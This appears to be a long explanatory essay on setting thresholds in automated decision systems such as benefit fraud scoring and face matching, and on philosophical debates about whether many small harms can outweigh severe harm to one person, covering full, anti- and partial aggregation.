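# Weighing concentrated harm to individuals against diffuse harm to many in automated decisions

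## What a threshold decides and who bears the errors

Banks, benefits agencies, police forces and online platforms use automated systems to pick out cases that may need action, such as a claim that looks fraudulent or a face that resembles one on a watchlist. Most of these systems give each case a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold, the score above which the organisation acts. Every such system makes mistakes. The people harmed by a wrong accusation are usually not the people harmed when a real offender gets through, so moving the threshold shifts harm from one group to the other. A wrong accusation often does concentrated harm, which is severe and falls on one person or a few. A missed case may do only diffuse harm, which is small for each person but falls on so many that the total can be large.

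### From a score to an action

The score usually comes from a statistical model fitted to past cases with known outcomes. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published a fairly simple example. Its case managers receive around 2 million online messages a month from people on Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, and a few of those messages suggest that somebody is at risk of harm. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, software searches each message for certain words and phrases and multiplies what it finds by a set of weights to calculate the probability that the message is urgent. If that probability is over the chosen threshold, the message appears in red on the case manager's screen.

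A score is not always a probability. Face-matching systems score how alike two images are, and Biometric Update reported a match threshold of 0.64 for a British immigration trial at the port of Holyhead in November 2025. A score of 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance that the two faces belong to the same person. Even a score that looks like a probability needs checking. If a model gives each person in a group a 10% chance of reoffending, about 10% of them should reoffend. Statisticians call this calibration. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk assessment in criminal justice, notes that very few validation studies report calibration.

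The model does not determine where the threshold should go. A common practice is to act on any probability above one half, which *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) describes as a convention without a clear principle behind it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether a court should treat a 45% chance of reoffending as high risk, or even a 20% chance, and whether the threshold should be lower for violent crimes. They conclude that the answer is normative, meaning that it depends on values and cannot come from the data alone.

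### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a case that the system flags although the person or post is innocent. A false negative is a guilty or harmful case that the system lets through. (The labels swap when a system looks for something good. If an employer's software searches for qualified applicants, the false negative is the one that costs a good candidate a job.)

Reducing one error increases the other because guilty and innocent cases overlap in their scores. An honest claimant who has just moved house and opened a new bank account may look a lot like a fraudster, and a careful fraudster may look ordinary. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more careful fraudsters and more honest claimants, while raising it clears more of both.

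Moving a model's threshold cannot reduce both kinds of error. A better model can, because its scores overlap less. Researchers measure this separation with the area under the curve (AUC), which takes in all possible thresholds. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a range of 0.64 to 0.73 for six tools that assess defendants before trial, which means the scores still overlap substantially, wherever a court sets the threshold.

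### An invented benefits agency

In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency scores 1,000,000 claims for fraud, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. Each fraudulent claim costs £2,000, and 30 million taxpayers share the total loss equally. The agency suspends payments on any claim that scores above a threshold. It can choose a strict threshold, which requires a high score, or a loose one, which requires a lower score.

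| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds stopped | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Frauds missed (false negatives) | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Innocent people suspended (false positives) | 500 | 4,000 |
| All claims flagged | 5,500 | 12,000 |
| Precision | 91% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 0.05% | 0.40% |
| Remaining loss per taxpayer | 33p | 13p |

Loosening the threshold stops 3,000 more frauds, worth £6 million, and so saves each taxpayer 20p. It also suspends 3,500 more innocent people. Some of them have no savings and fall behind on rent.

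Precision is the share of flagged cases that the system flagged correctly, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. People often confuse the two. At the loose threshold, the 4,000 wrongly suspended claimants make up a third of everyone the agency suspends, but only 0.4% of the 990,000 honest claimants. An agency that wants to reassure the public will be tempted to quote the 0.4%.

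Precision is also an average, so it can hide the effect of changing the threshold. Loosening the threshold adds 6,500 claims, of which 3,500 are honest. Two-thirds of all the people suspended at the loose threshold have committed fraud, but more than half of those added by the change have not. Anyone considering moving a threshold should look at the cases between the old and new scores, since only their treatment changes.

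Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, does not settle which threshold is better. It is 99.45% for the strict threshold and 99.40% for the loose one, and an agency that never suspended anybody would still be 99% accurate. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, warns about this problem in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023). If 90% of the emails in an inbox are spam, a filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate but blocks every genuine email.

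As an alternative to accuracy, British police guidance (College of Policing, *Appendix 1*, 2025) recommends precision together with recall, which is the share of real cases that the system finds. Recall is 50% at the invented agency's strict threshold and 80% at its loose one. The overall figure is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum, which gives 0.65 for the strict threshold and 0.73 for the loose one. Accuracy slightly favours the strict threshold, while the College's measure clearly favours the loose one. Neither formula accounts for how much harm an error does, so it would be odd to choose a threshold by either one.

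### Rare cases and false alarms

The base rate is the share of cases that are of the kind the system is meant to detect. At the invented agency it is 1%. Suppose fraud became ten times rarer, with only 1,000 fraudulent claims in the million, and the system still caught 80% of frauds and wrongly flagged 0.4% of honest claims. The agency would stop 800 frauds and suspend about 4,000 innocent people. Precision would fall from 67% to about 17%, even though the system's error rates had not changed.

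Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, uses a more extreme case to argue against police face matching. If a system with a false positive rate of 0.1% scans 100,000 innocent people, it raises 100 false alarms, and if the crowd contains one real suspect, an alert has a 99% chance of pointing at an innocent person. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on the 0.1%. The WA Government's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports that a police trial in Western Australia produced 9 incorrect alerts from 1,380,882 scanned faces, a rate of 0.00065%. There were only 292 alerts in total, so about 3% of them were wrong. An officer who is about to stop a person should consider the 3%, because the 0.00065% describes the risk to somebody walking past the camera.

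False negatives are harder to count than false positives. The example supplies the number of frauds the invented agency missed, but in practice an undetected fraud tends to leave no record. DWP's message system has a similar problem. Its developers relied on flags from staff who had looked only at messages containing certain key words, so the data may list some urgent messages as non-urgent. DWP gives a recall of 79.7% for 2024, but the true figure could be lower because the system may also miss urgent messages that the staff never saw.

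### Who bears each error

The harm from a false positive depends on what the organisation does with a flag. DWP's message system had a precision of 15.3% in 2024, so about 85 of every 100 flags were wrong. DWP expects this for such a rare outcome, and it is tolerable because a wrong flag mostly takes up some of a case manager's attention, and staff still answer the messages that the system misses. The same precision would be unacceptable if each flag stopped somebody's income.

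Human review lies between those extremes. DWP also uses a model to score requests for advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first Universal Credit money. According to Counsel, a magazine for barristers, the model passes claimants who score above the threshold to staff. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* says that an employee then decides, and that claimants the employee approves wait a median of one day longer than those approved automatically. A claimant who is wrongly flagged but then approved suffers much less harm than one who is wrongly flagged and then refused.

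In the invented benefit fraud example, false positives are severe and the losses from missed fraud are diffuse. A wrongly suspended claimant may lose the money for food and rent, while no taxpayer loses more than a few pence. This pattern makes the comparison most awkward because taxpayers' losses total millions of pounds, yet no individual taxpayer would notice their share.

An argument for protecting the few from severe harm favours flagging fewer cases in benefit fraud but more in payment scams. Suppose a bank scores outgoing payments and holds the suspicious ones until it has spoken to the customer. A false positive usually means a delay and an annoying phone call, but a false negative can mean that somebody sends their life savings to a criminal. A loose threshold therefore inconveniences many customers slightly to spare a few of them a disaster. A hold can also do serious harm, for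 example by making a customer lose a house purchase.

When a platform decides whether to report a user to the police, either kind of error may cause severe harm. A false report can lead to a search, an arrest and a ruined reputation, while a missed case can leave a child with an abuser. Both errors concentrate harm on individuals, so the problem of adding up many tiny harms hardly arises. The choice of threshold depends much more on how many people each option would hurt and how badly.

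Whichever of these patterns applies, live face scanning also intrudes slightly on everyone who passes the camera, even if the system works perfectly. Moving the threshold does not change this, because the camera has to read a face before the system can score it. The intrusion therefore matters to whether the police should run the system at all, or in a particular place, but has little bearing on where they set the threshold.

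A diffuse loss can also become concentrated. The invented agency's losses are diffuse only because all taxpayers share them, at 33p each. If the government instead took the £10 million that the strict threshold lets through out of the agency's own budget, and the agency closed a hardship fund to cover it, the families who depended on that fund would bear the loss. So it is worth finding out who would go short before treating a money loss as diffuse.

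### What the choice leaves open

Even if the agency had perfect information, and so knew that the loose threshold saves £6 million and suspends 3,500 more innocent people, it would still not know which threshold to choose.

Technical work on thresholds generally assumes that someone has already judged how bad each kind of error is. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) treats the choice of threshold as a balance between missing fewer dangerous cases, keeping the number of interventions manageable and reducing disparities between groups, and someone has to decide how much weight each gets. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) asks for a ratio of how bad the two errors are. Rating a false negative as four times as bad as a false positive means accepting four false positives to avoid one false negative. A formula can then give the best threshold, but the ratio has to come from a view about how bad the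 two harms are.

In the running example, dividing the £6 million saving by the 3,500 extra innocent people suspended gives about £1,714 per person. Nobody loses that amount, because the £6 million is made up of 30 million savings of 20p. Comparing a wrongful suspension with a £1,714 loss therefore assumes that the combined savings have moral weight against one person's missed rent, which is the point people disagree about.

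Totals also leave out how the risk of harm is spread and who is harmed. Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, imagine a group of 100 people, one of whom must suffer a harm. A policymaker could pick Bob, toss a coin between Bob and Chloe, or hold a lottery among all 100. The expected harm is the same each time, yet the options strike most of us as very different. They try to explain such reactions and do not say which policy is right. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, point out that if a policy hurts 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, it seems to matter whether chance selected them or they all come from one poor minority. The table would look the same whether the 3,500 extra suspensions fell on people at random or all on one such minority.

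Even what counts as a harm is in some doubt. Beckers and colleagues measure harm from a default, a level of wellbeing below which a person counts as harmed. If the default for taxpayers is a system without fraud, the strict threshold leaves each of them 33p below it. If the default is the loss they already bear under the strict threshold, loosening the threshold gives each of them a 20p benefit but doesn't spare them any harm. The innocent claimant who loses an income is worse off under either default. It is still disputed whether 30 million people with 20p each at stake can together have a stronger case than that claimant.

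## Deciding whether small harms may be added together

Utilitarians think that 30 million taxpayers with 20p each at stake could have a stronger case than one claimant who loses an income. They judge an option by everyone's total wellbeing, so 30 million equal losses count for 30 million times as much as one. This is full aggregation, the view that enough small harms can always outweigh one large harm. Anti-aggregationists never add together harms to different people. They compare the claimant's loss with each taxpayer's loss separately, and no taxpayer has more than 20p at stake.

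### The utilitarian sum

Let H stand for how bad a wrongful suspension is for a claimant, and h for how bad it is for a taxpayer to lose 20p. At the invented benefits agency, loosening the threshold adds 3,500 wrongful suspensions and spares 30 million people a 20p loss. It is the better option if 30,000,000 × h is greater than 3,500 × H, which is true if a wrongful suspension is less than about 8,571 times as bad as losing 20p. (A strict utilitarian would also count what the fraudsters gain, which weakens the case for loosening.)

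This differs from the earlier sum in pounds because utilitarians add up wellbeing. Losing £1,714 does far more damage to one person on a low income than losing 20p each does to 8,571 people, though the money lost is the same. A utilitarian may therefore prefer the strict threshold, but can't treat the number of taxpayers as irrelevant. If a suspension is 100,000 times as bad as losing 20p, the loose threshold becomes better once more than 350 million people save 20p each.

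One might give 20p no weight because hardly anyone would notice it. *Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit, 1978) describes a similar and common assumption about pain, that below some level it is bad for the sufferer but does not make the outcome worse. Even many such pains together would then count for nothing, because each would add zero to the total.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn suggests that it is risky to dismiss harms because each one is small. Someone wears a device that passes electric current through the body, and receives $10,000 each time the current rises by an amount too small to feel. After 1,000 increases, the wearer is in so much pain that they would give back all the money to return to zero. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, concludes that some of the increases must have made a real difference, even if the wearer could not feel them. Similarly, if 500 public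 decisions each cost each taxpayer 20p and officials dismiss every one as trivial, each taxpayer still ends up £100 poorer.

The standard objection to full aggregation is that it lets trivial harms outweigh a life. Norcross imagines a vast number of people whose minor headaches will last another hour unless somebody kills an innocent person. If harms add up, some finite number of headaches would justify the killing. Norcross defends this conclusion, but most people find it appalling. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, counts it among the well-known problems with maximising total wellbeing.

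### From one death to many headaches

The defence starts from a claim that few people would dispute. A mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, but one person's sprain is not worse than billions of people's headaches. Likewise, enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle. Norcross thinks this pattern continues up to mutilations, enough of which would be worse than one death. So one death is better than some number of mutilations, which are better than some larger number of lesser injuries, and so on down to sprains and headaches. Therefore, one death is better than some number of headaches.

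This argument works only if every link in the chain holds and a finite number of links connects death to headaches. "Better than" must also be transitive, meaning that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The argument also depends on the consequentialist premise that people may always bring about the better outcome. Without that premise, the killing could still be wrong even if the headaches were worse than the death.

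Anyone who denies a link has to name a harm so bad that one case is worse than any number of cases of the next most severe harm. Death is the obvious candidate, but choosing it implies that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, which Norcross doubts anyone seriously believes.

Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, discusses a subtler way to deny that enough headaches can outweigh a death. Perhaps the total badness of headaches rises towards a ceiling that is lower than the badness of a death. Steuwer objects that if serious harms also have a ceiling, saving one more person from a severe disability counts for almost nothing once a rescuer is already saving enough others from it. Curing somebody's headache could then matter more than saving that extra person.

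The number of links matters because a chain of ever milder harms might never reach a mild one. If death rated 100 for badness and the harms below it rated 75, 62.5, 56.25 and so on, the ratings would never fall below 50. This possibility is a weak objection to Norcross, whose chain runs through ordinary injuries with no obvious gap.

The philosopher Larry Temkin, building on an example by Stuart Rachels, denies that "better than" is transitive. He compares a series of very long lives. The first contains two years of torture, the next contains four years of slightly milder torture, and the last contains nothing worse than a hangnail for millions of years. Each life seems better than the next, yet the first seems worse than the last. Norcross replies that nobody can picture such lengths of time. If the last life is 32 million years long, two years are the same fraction of it as 2.6 minutes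 are of an eighty-year life.

Giving up transitivity can also leave someone with no best option. Norcross describes the driver of a runaway trolley who must cause one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, then whichever the driver picks, another option would have been better. An official choosing between three thresholds could face the same problem.

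The consequentialist premise is easier to give up. Parfit suggests that the urgency of people's moral claims does not always match the badness of outcomes. Someone could therefore accept that the headaches are worse in total and still think the person about to die has the stronger claim to help. Norcross's chain does not refute this position, because it is only a ranking of outcomes.

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, gives a shorter chain of comparisons that uses risk. In this chain, one death is better than five million people each facing a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since about five of them would die on average. Those risks are better than five million day-long headaches. Someone who looks at each person's prospects could reject the first step, because certain death is far worse than a one-in-a-million risk of dying.

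### Lives and speed limits

Norcross also argues that most people already accept some deaths for the sake of convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives each year, and the main benefit of higher limits is quicker journeys. Yet most people do not think the government has a duty to impose it. Anyone who does think so faces the same question about 40 miles per hour, then 30, and eventually about banning private cars.

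Norcross examines eight possible differences between keeping a higher speed limit and killing somebody to cure headaches, and rejects them all. An official defending the loose threshold might appeal to several of them. One is that nobody knows in advance who will die on the roads or whom the agency will wrongly suspend. Norcross replies that a governor who bombs a city without knowing who is still alive there acts no better than one who lists the survivors before killing them. The official might also argue that the public voted for the government that set the policy, but only about 39% of eligible Americans voted in the 1994 congressional elections, and many road victims are children, who cannot vote.

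A more serious difference is that legislators only let people die on the roads, whereas the headache case involves killing. To remove this difference, Norcross imagines Fred, who has the only cure for a neighbouring town's headaches and is rushing to catch a train there when he passes a drowning baby. If he leaves the baby, he only lets it die, but this seems about as wrong as killing someone to cure the headaches.

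If the difference between doing harm and allowing it matters, it counts against the loose threshold. An agency does harm when it suspends an innocent claimant, but only allows harm when it fails to prevent a fraud. Wrongful suspensions would then be harder to defend than road deaths.

The speed-limit case is good evidence that few people would protect life no matter how much inconvenience it caused. It is weaker evidence for full aggregation, because a speed limit imposes only a small risk on each person, and most of those people also get the faster journeys.

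### Comparing people one at a time

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagines six people who will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance, even if there were fifty others instead of five. Each of the others would lose one life, as David would, and nobody would suffer a greater loss because more people died. Similarly, many people's headaches do not add up to anyone having a migraine. Taurek therefore compares the harm one person faces with the harm any other single person faces.

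Parfit replies that people who add up pains mean that many lesser pains can together be as bad as one great pain, not that anybody feels the total. Fifty headaches involve more suffering than one, whether one person has them all or fifty people have one each. Taurek thinks that tossing a coin shows equal concern for everyone, but Parfit thinks that saving the larger group does, because each person "counts for one" and so more people "count for more."

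Taurek also discusses a case that fits a public agency better than the drug case does. A Coast Guard captain must choose whether to first evacuate a large group from the north of a volcanic island or a few people from the south. The ship belongs to all the islanders, so the captain should follow a policy they could all have agreed to in advance. If none of them knew where they would be during an eruption, they could agree to save the larger group first, because that gives each person the best chance of being saved. But people who already live in the south would be paying for a ship that goes north first.

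Taxpayers who might one day need benefits could likewise accept a small risk of wrongful suspension in return for lower losses. But people who are much more likely to be wrongly flagged, perhaps because they often move house, are in the same position as the southerners. They have good reason to reject a policy that suits everyone else.

T. M. Scanlon developed a fuller theory, contractualism, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Under this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that "no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for general agreement (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Each objection to a principle has to come from a single person, so a million people cannot combine their small complaints into a large one.

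In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. The match will last another hour, and his injury will not get worse in that time. Scanlon thinks they should free Jones at once, however many people are watching. Each viewer would miss only 15 minutes of football, while Jones would otherwise suffer an hour of shocks.

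Most people agree about Jones, but this may be because he is much worse off than any viewer and they think the worst-off should come first. Parfit separates this reason from the size of the harm by asking whether to save one person with arthritis from blindness or many blind people from arthritis. Anyone left without help would have both conditions, so they would all be equally badly off, but blindness is the larger harm. People who would help the many here do not believe that the larger harm always comes first. Benefit claimants are usually poorer than the average taxpayer, so someone could accept adding up harms and still oppose the loose threshold because claimants are worse off.

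### The separateness of persons

A person may sensibly accept a painful hour at the dentist to avoid months of toothache, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the relief. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, as if its members were one person. He thought they neglected what philosophers call the separateness of persons. Jones gets nothing from the viewers' enjoyment, and a suspended claimant can't pay rent with the 20p that other people each save.

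That is true, but it does not show that adding up harms is always wrong. When a rescuer saves five people and lets one die, nobody compensates the person who dies either. Most philosophers who appeal to the separateness of persons still think the rescuer should save the five, so a lack of compensation alone cannot rule out counting people.

Steuwer draws on Thomas Nagel's idea that impartial concern means imagining oneself in each person's position separately, without merging everyone into a single point of view. This idea gives an agency good reason to justify its threshold to each person it wrongly suspends, but it leaves open whether the justification can mention how many other people benefit.

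The separateness of persons does show that adding up harms means some people bear losses for gains that go to others. Compensation can reduce those losses. The savings from loosening the threshold would let the agency pay each extra person it wrongly suspends up to £1,714. If a smaller payment fully made up for the harm, everyone could be better off. However, money may not make up for losing a home, and the agency would first have to find out which claimants were innocent.

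### Saving the greater number without adding

Few people would toss a coin to decide between saving one life and saving fifty. Scanlon agrees that a rescuer should save the greater number, but tries to explain why without adding up harms. *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* (Doggett 2009) illustrates his argument with three people who need medicine to survive. If Alan is alone, the rescuer must save him. If Bob needs the medicine too and there is only enough for one of them, their claims balance, and the rescuer may save either. Then Christine arrives, and she could share the medicine with Bob. Scanlon argues that if the rescuer may still choose Alan, Christine can complain that her life has made no difference. He concludes that her claim should break the tie, so the rescuer should save her and Bob.

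Steuwer compares this to finding the larger of two sets by pairing off their members, which requires no counting. The rescuer matches Alan with Bob, and Christine is left over.

Doggett objects that Christine makes a difference even if the rescuer may choose Alan, because a rescuer who saves Bob must now save her too. A weighted lottery that gave her and Bob a two-in-three chance of rescue would also take account of her. Scanlon replies that her need is a reason to save her, not merely to improve her odds. Steuwer also thinks the rescuer should save the pair, but accepts that breaking the tie is not the only way to make Christine count. The tie-breaking argument therefore shows how an anti-aggregationist can favour the greater number, but does not prove Taurek wrong.

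Tie-breaking also applies only when the individual harms are equal. Suppose a rescuer can save either one person from death or 1,000 people from losing the use of their legs. Death is the larger harm, so the one person wins every one-to-one comparison and should be saved, even if a million people were on the other side. The standard objection to anti-aggregation is that it cannot justify ever saving the many from a slightly smaller harm. It also produces abrupt changes. Under this view, the rescuer should save one person who would lose 30 years of life over 1,000 others who would lose 29 years each, but should save the 1,000 if they would also lose 30 years each.

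Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, thinks that saving enough people's legs should outweigh saving one life, but that preventing any number of headaches should not. On this view, called partial aggregation, harms add up only when they are close enough in size to the largest harm weighed against them.

### Where each view would put the threshold

Comparing people one at a time rules out the loose threshold at the benefits agency, because a lost income is far worse than a 20p loss. But it seems to rule out the strict threshold too. If the agency suspended nobody, fraud would cost each taxpayer about 67p instead of 33p, and 500 more innocent people would keep their incomes. No single taxpayer's extra loss outweighs the loss of even one of those incomes. Anti-aggregation therefore appears to forbid automatic suspension as long as it gravely harms even one innocent person to save everyone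 else a few pence.

An anti-aggregationist could reply that the 67p figure depends on the amount of fraud staying fixed. Fraud would probably grow if people knew that the agency never stopped a payment, and the government might eventually cut benefits to cover the losses. Some claimants would then lose their incomes under either policy, and tie-breaking would favour the policy that cost fewer people their incomes. The agency could also keep paying flagged claimants while an employee checked their claims. That is compatible with anti-aggregation, because a false positive would no longer stop anyone's income.

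When a bank screens payments for scams, anti-aggregation leads to the opposite extreme. It implies that the bank should hold a million more payments if that would save one more customer from ruin. Because the number of small harms makes no difference on this view, the bank should keep lowering the threshold until it checks every payment that could ruin somebody, unless the delays themselves start to do grave harm.

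Full aggregation does give the agency a reason to stop once the extra calls and delays outweigh the ruin they prevent. But an agency that reasoned this way would have to accept that saving enough taxpayers 20p each could justify leaving an innocent claimant destitute.

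## Letting only harms of comparable size add up

Partial aggregation lets an agency count people without accepting that conclusion. The agency adds up only harms close enough in size to the largest harm on the other side, so no number of 20p losses can outweigh the loss of an innocent claimant's home.

### Discarding weak claims before adding

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, developed the best-known version, which he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. Everyone who stands to suffer a harm has a claim, or moral demand, for help. The claim is stronger the more the person would lose and the worse off they would be without help. The decision-maker compares each claim with the strongest claim on the other side and discards it if it is too weak by comparison. The decision-maker then adds up the strengths of the remaining, "relevant" claims and chooses the option with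 the largest total.

Suppose a rescuer can save one person from death, five people from losing a limb, or a million people from a headache. The table uses invented strengths for their claims to be helped and counts a claim as relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim.

| | Strength of each claim | People | Full total | Total of relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
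| Death | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Lost limbs | 25 | 5 | 125 | 125 |
| Headaches | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Full aggregation favours curing the headaches, anti-aggregation favours preventing the death, and Aggregate Relevant Claims favours saving the limbs. Under this last view, if only three people were about to lose a limb, their total would be 75 and the rescuer should prevent the death. Adding a billion headaches would not change what the rescuer should do.

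The idea of relevance dates back to at least the 1990s, when the philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a Principle of Irrelevant Utilities. Tomlin (2017), in *On limited aggregation*, summarises it as the view that some gains and losses are too small to consider when others have much more at stake. In one of Kamm's cases, we can either save one person's life, or save another person's life and cure a third person's sore throat. If any extra claim could break a tie, the sore throat would settle who lives, but Kamm's principle excludes it from the decision. Scanlon also accepts that numbers matter when the smaller harm is serious enough to be relevant to the larger one, although this is hard to fit into a theory that allows only individual objections.

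### What people may prefer for themselves

The procedure needs a reason for discarding some claims and keeping others. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) bases this reason on how much selfishness is acceptable. Suppose someone has enough money either to prevent their own paraplegia or to cure a stranger's fatal illness, and nobody else can help. Saving the stranger would be admirable, but most people would not call it a duty. A person may therefore choose to avoid paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life, which makes paraplegia relevant to death. Headaches are irrelevant to death because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid one.

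The test provides a justification to give the people whose claims lose out. Steuwer points out that a person with a headache would themselves have to save the dying stranger rather than cure their own headache, so they can hardly complain when a rescuer with no special concern for them makes the same choice. An official can apply the test to money too. A taxpayer could not decently keep 20p if giving it up would save an innocent person from eviction, but might be entitled to keep savings that protected their own home.

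Brown (2022), in *Aggregation and self-sacrifice*, objects that the test falsely links favouring aggregation with favouring egoism. An extreme altruist thinks people must always give way to a stranger with more to lose. On the test, this means that no smaller harm is ever relevant to a larger one, so the altruist has to reject aggregation. An egoist who thinks people may put their own headache before a stranger's life has to accept full aggregation. Yet many utilitarians add up headaches and also think people should make large sacrifices for strangers, and these views seem consistent.

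This damages the rationale more than the procedure, because relevance could rest on something else. According to Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Kamm thinks it would disrespect a dying person to consider somebody else's finger, and the philosopher Victor Tadros thinks the threat of death keeps the finger from creating a duty. The dispute over personal permissions continues in *Aggregation and Permitting Reasons* (2025), which replies to an account by Theron Pummer. Pummer partially aggregates the reasons that require people to help, and combines this with individual reasons that permit them not to. The reply concludes that the two are harder to reconcile than Pummer suggests.

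### An arbitrary line

Any rule for relevance also needs a cutoff. Under the one-tenth rule in the table, eleven people with claims of strength 10 outweigh one death, but a billion people with claims of 9.9 count for nothing. Reducing the weight of small claims gradually would not remove the cutoff. Enough claims of any fixed weight above zero would outweigh the death, so the weight has to reach zero at some point.

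John Halstead suspects that defenders draw the line wherever it produces the answers they already wanted. Voorhoeve replies that confident judgements about cases are legitimate evidence for a principle if the principle also has independent support. That is a normal way to argue in ethics, but it can't show exactly where acceptable selfishness ends. This vagueness matters little when an official compares 20p with somebody's home, but a great deal when a million people would each lose £300, because that loss is a minor nuisance to some households and a missed rent payment to others.

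### Groups with mixed claims

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone in a group faces the same harm, which is seldom true in practice. One wrongly suspended claimant may have savings and only be annoyed, while another loses a tenancy. Tomlin shows that Aggregate Relevant Claims becomes ambiguous when a group contains claims of different strengths. It could require a claim to be strong enough relative to the strongest claim anywhere in the decision, or only relative to the strongest claim in the opposing group, and both readings cause problems.

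To see why, assume that ten severe impairments outweigh one death and ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment, but that mild impairments are irrelevant when weighed against a death. A rescuer who can save either 1,000 people from mild impairment or ten from severe impairment should save the 1,000. Then a dying person joins the 1,000. If the strongest claim in either group determines which harms count, the mild impairments no longer count, and the ten severe impairments outweigh the one death. The rescuer would then have to save the ten, although the only change is that the larger group gained someone with a more urgent claim.

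If whether a harm counts depends only on the harms in the opposing group, equal claims can be treated unequally. Suppose a rescuer can save either one dying person or ten people facing severe impairment, and should save the ten. If the same number of people facing mild impairment then joins each group, those in the dying person's group count because their harms are weighed against severe impairments, while those in the other group don't because theirs are weighed against a death. Adding enough of these people to both groups would reverse the decision.

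The philosopher Joe Horton turned this kind of problem into a dilemma. Hart explains it with hospital wards, assuming that four lost limbs are as bad as one death, two lost fingers are as bad as one lost limb, and lost fingers are irrelevant when weighed against a death. Ward A has one dying patient, and Ward B has 1,000 patients who will each lose a finger. The hospital can treat only one ward and should choose Ward A. Before it acts, 100 patients who will each lose a limb arrive in Ward A, and five arrive in Ward B. Some versions of partial aggregation now compare Ward B's five lost limbs with the death, and its 1,000 lost fingers with Ward A's 100 lost limbs. Ward B's harm is greater in both comparisons, so on these versions the hospital should switch to Ward B, even though Ward A gained twenty times as many patients with the same injury.

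Hart agrees that this result is fatal to any version that produces it, but thinks other versions can avoid it by staying with Ward A. Those versions then face the other half of the dilemma, which concerns combining choices. In the next table, paraplegia falls between death and a lost limb, and a lost finger is relevant to paraplegia.

| Choice | Whom to save |
|---|---|
| 1 death or 5 lost limbs | The limbs |
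| 100 paraplegias or 1,000 lost fingers | The fingers |
| 1 death or 1,000 lost fingers | The dying person |
| 100 paraplegias or 5 lost limbs | The people facing paraplegia |

Suppose the hospital merges the wards, so that it must save either the dying person and the 100 people facing paraplegia or everyone facing a lost limb or finger. The top two rows suggest saving the limbs and fingers, while the bottom two suggest the opposite. Whatever the hospital does, it will save people it did not choose to save when it considered them separately. Hart concludes that no version of partial aggregation can avoid this result.

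He does not think it refutes the view, because combining things often changes their value. A football team may have the better player in every position and still lose to a team whose members play well together. Claims interact too, since the lost fingers count against paraplegia but stop counting once somebody's life is also at stake. This explanation is reasonable, but in practice an agency could get different answers depending on whether it chose thresholds for two regions separately or together, so whoever decides what counts as a single decision may determine the outcome.

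Steuwer offers a more detailed repair. The rescuer starts with the strongest claims and balances them against relevant claims on the other side, and whatever is left over decides the matter. A person with a strong claim can also veto the use of claims that are irrelevant to it, if counting those claims would leave that person without help. In the hospital, the dying patient can veto counting the lost fingers, so Ward A wins with its 100 lost limbs against five. Hart thinks this proposal still faces a version of the first ward problem.

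Brown (2019), in *Is close enough good enough?*, examined a range of mathematically precise versions of the view that harms add up when they are "close enough" in size, found problems with several of them, and proposed a new version to avoid those problems. The phrase "close enough" therefore leaves much of the theory unsettled, and an organisation that adopts it as a policy would still have to tell its staff how to handle mixed groups.

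### An unused option that changes the choice

Adding a third group causes a different problem. Voorhoeve imagines a choice between saving a billion people from losing a finger and saving 1,000 from paraplegia. He assumes that the rescuer should save the fingers. He then adds the option of saving one person from death instead. Paraplegia is serious enough to be weighed against death and a lost finger is not, so the rescuer should now prevent the paraplegias. The dying person's presence changes the decision even though the rescuer lets that person die in either case.

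Norcross, Parfit and Halstead all find this hard to accept. It seems odd to investigate whether one could save a person one does not intend to save, and odder still to let that person die but change course out of respect for them.

Voorhoeve replies with an everyday case. You have a spare room and could take in an asylum seeker, but you may choose to live alone, because you have no duty to host a stranger for months. Then an old friend asks to stay, and you once promised to return the favour. You may not break that promise just to keep your privacy, but you may break it to take in the asylum seeker, which does far more good. The friend's request rules out living alone, even if the friend does not get the room. Similarly, the dying person's claim rules out saving fingers but leaves the rescuer free to prevent the paraplegias.

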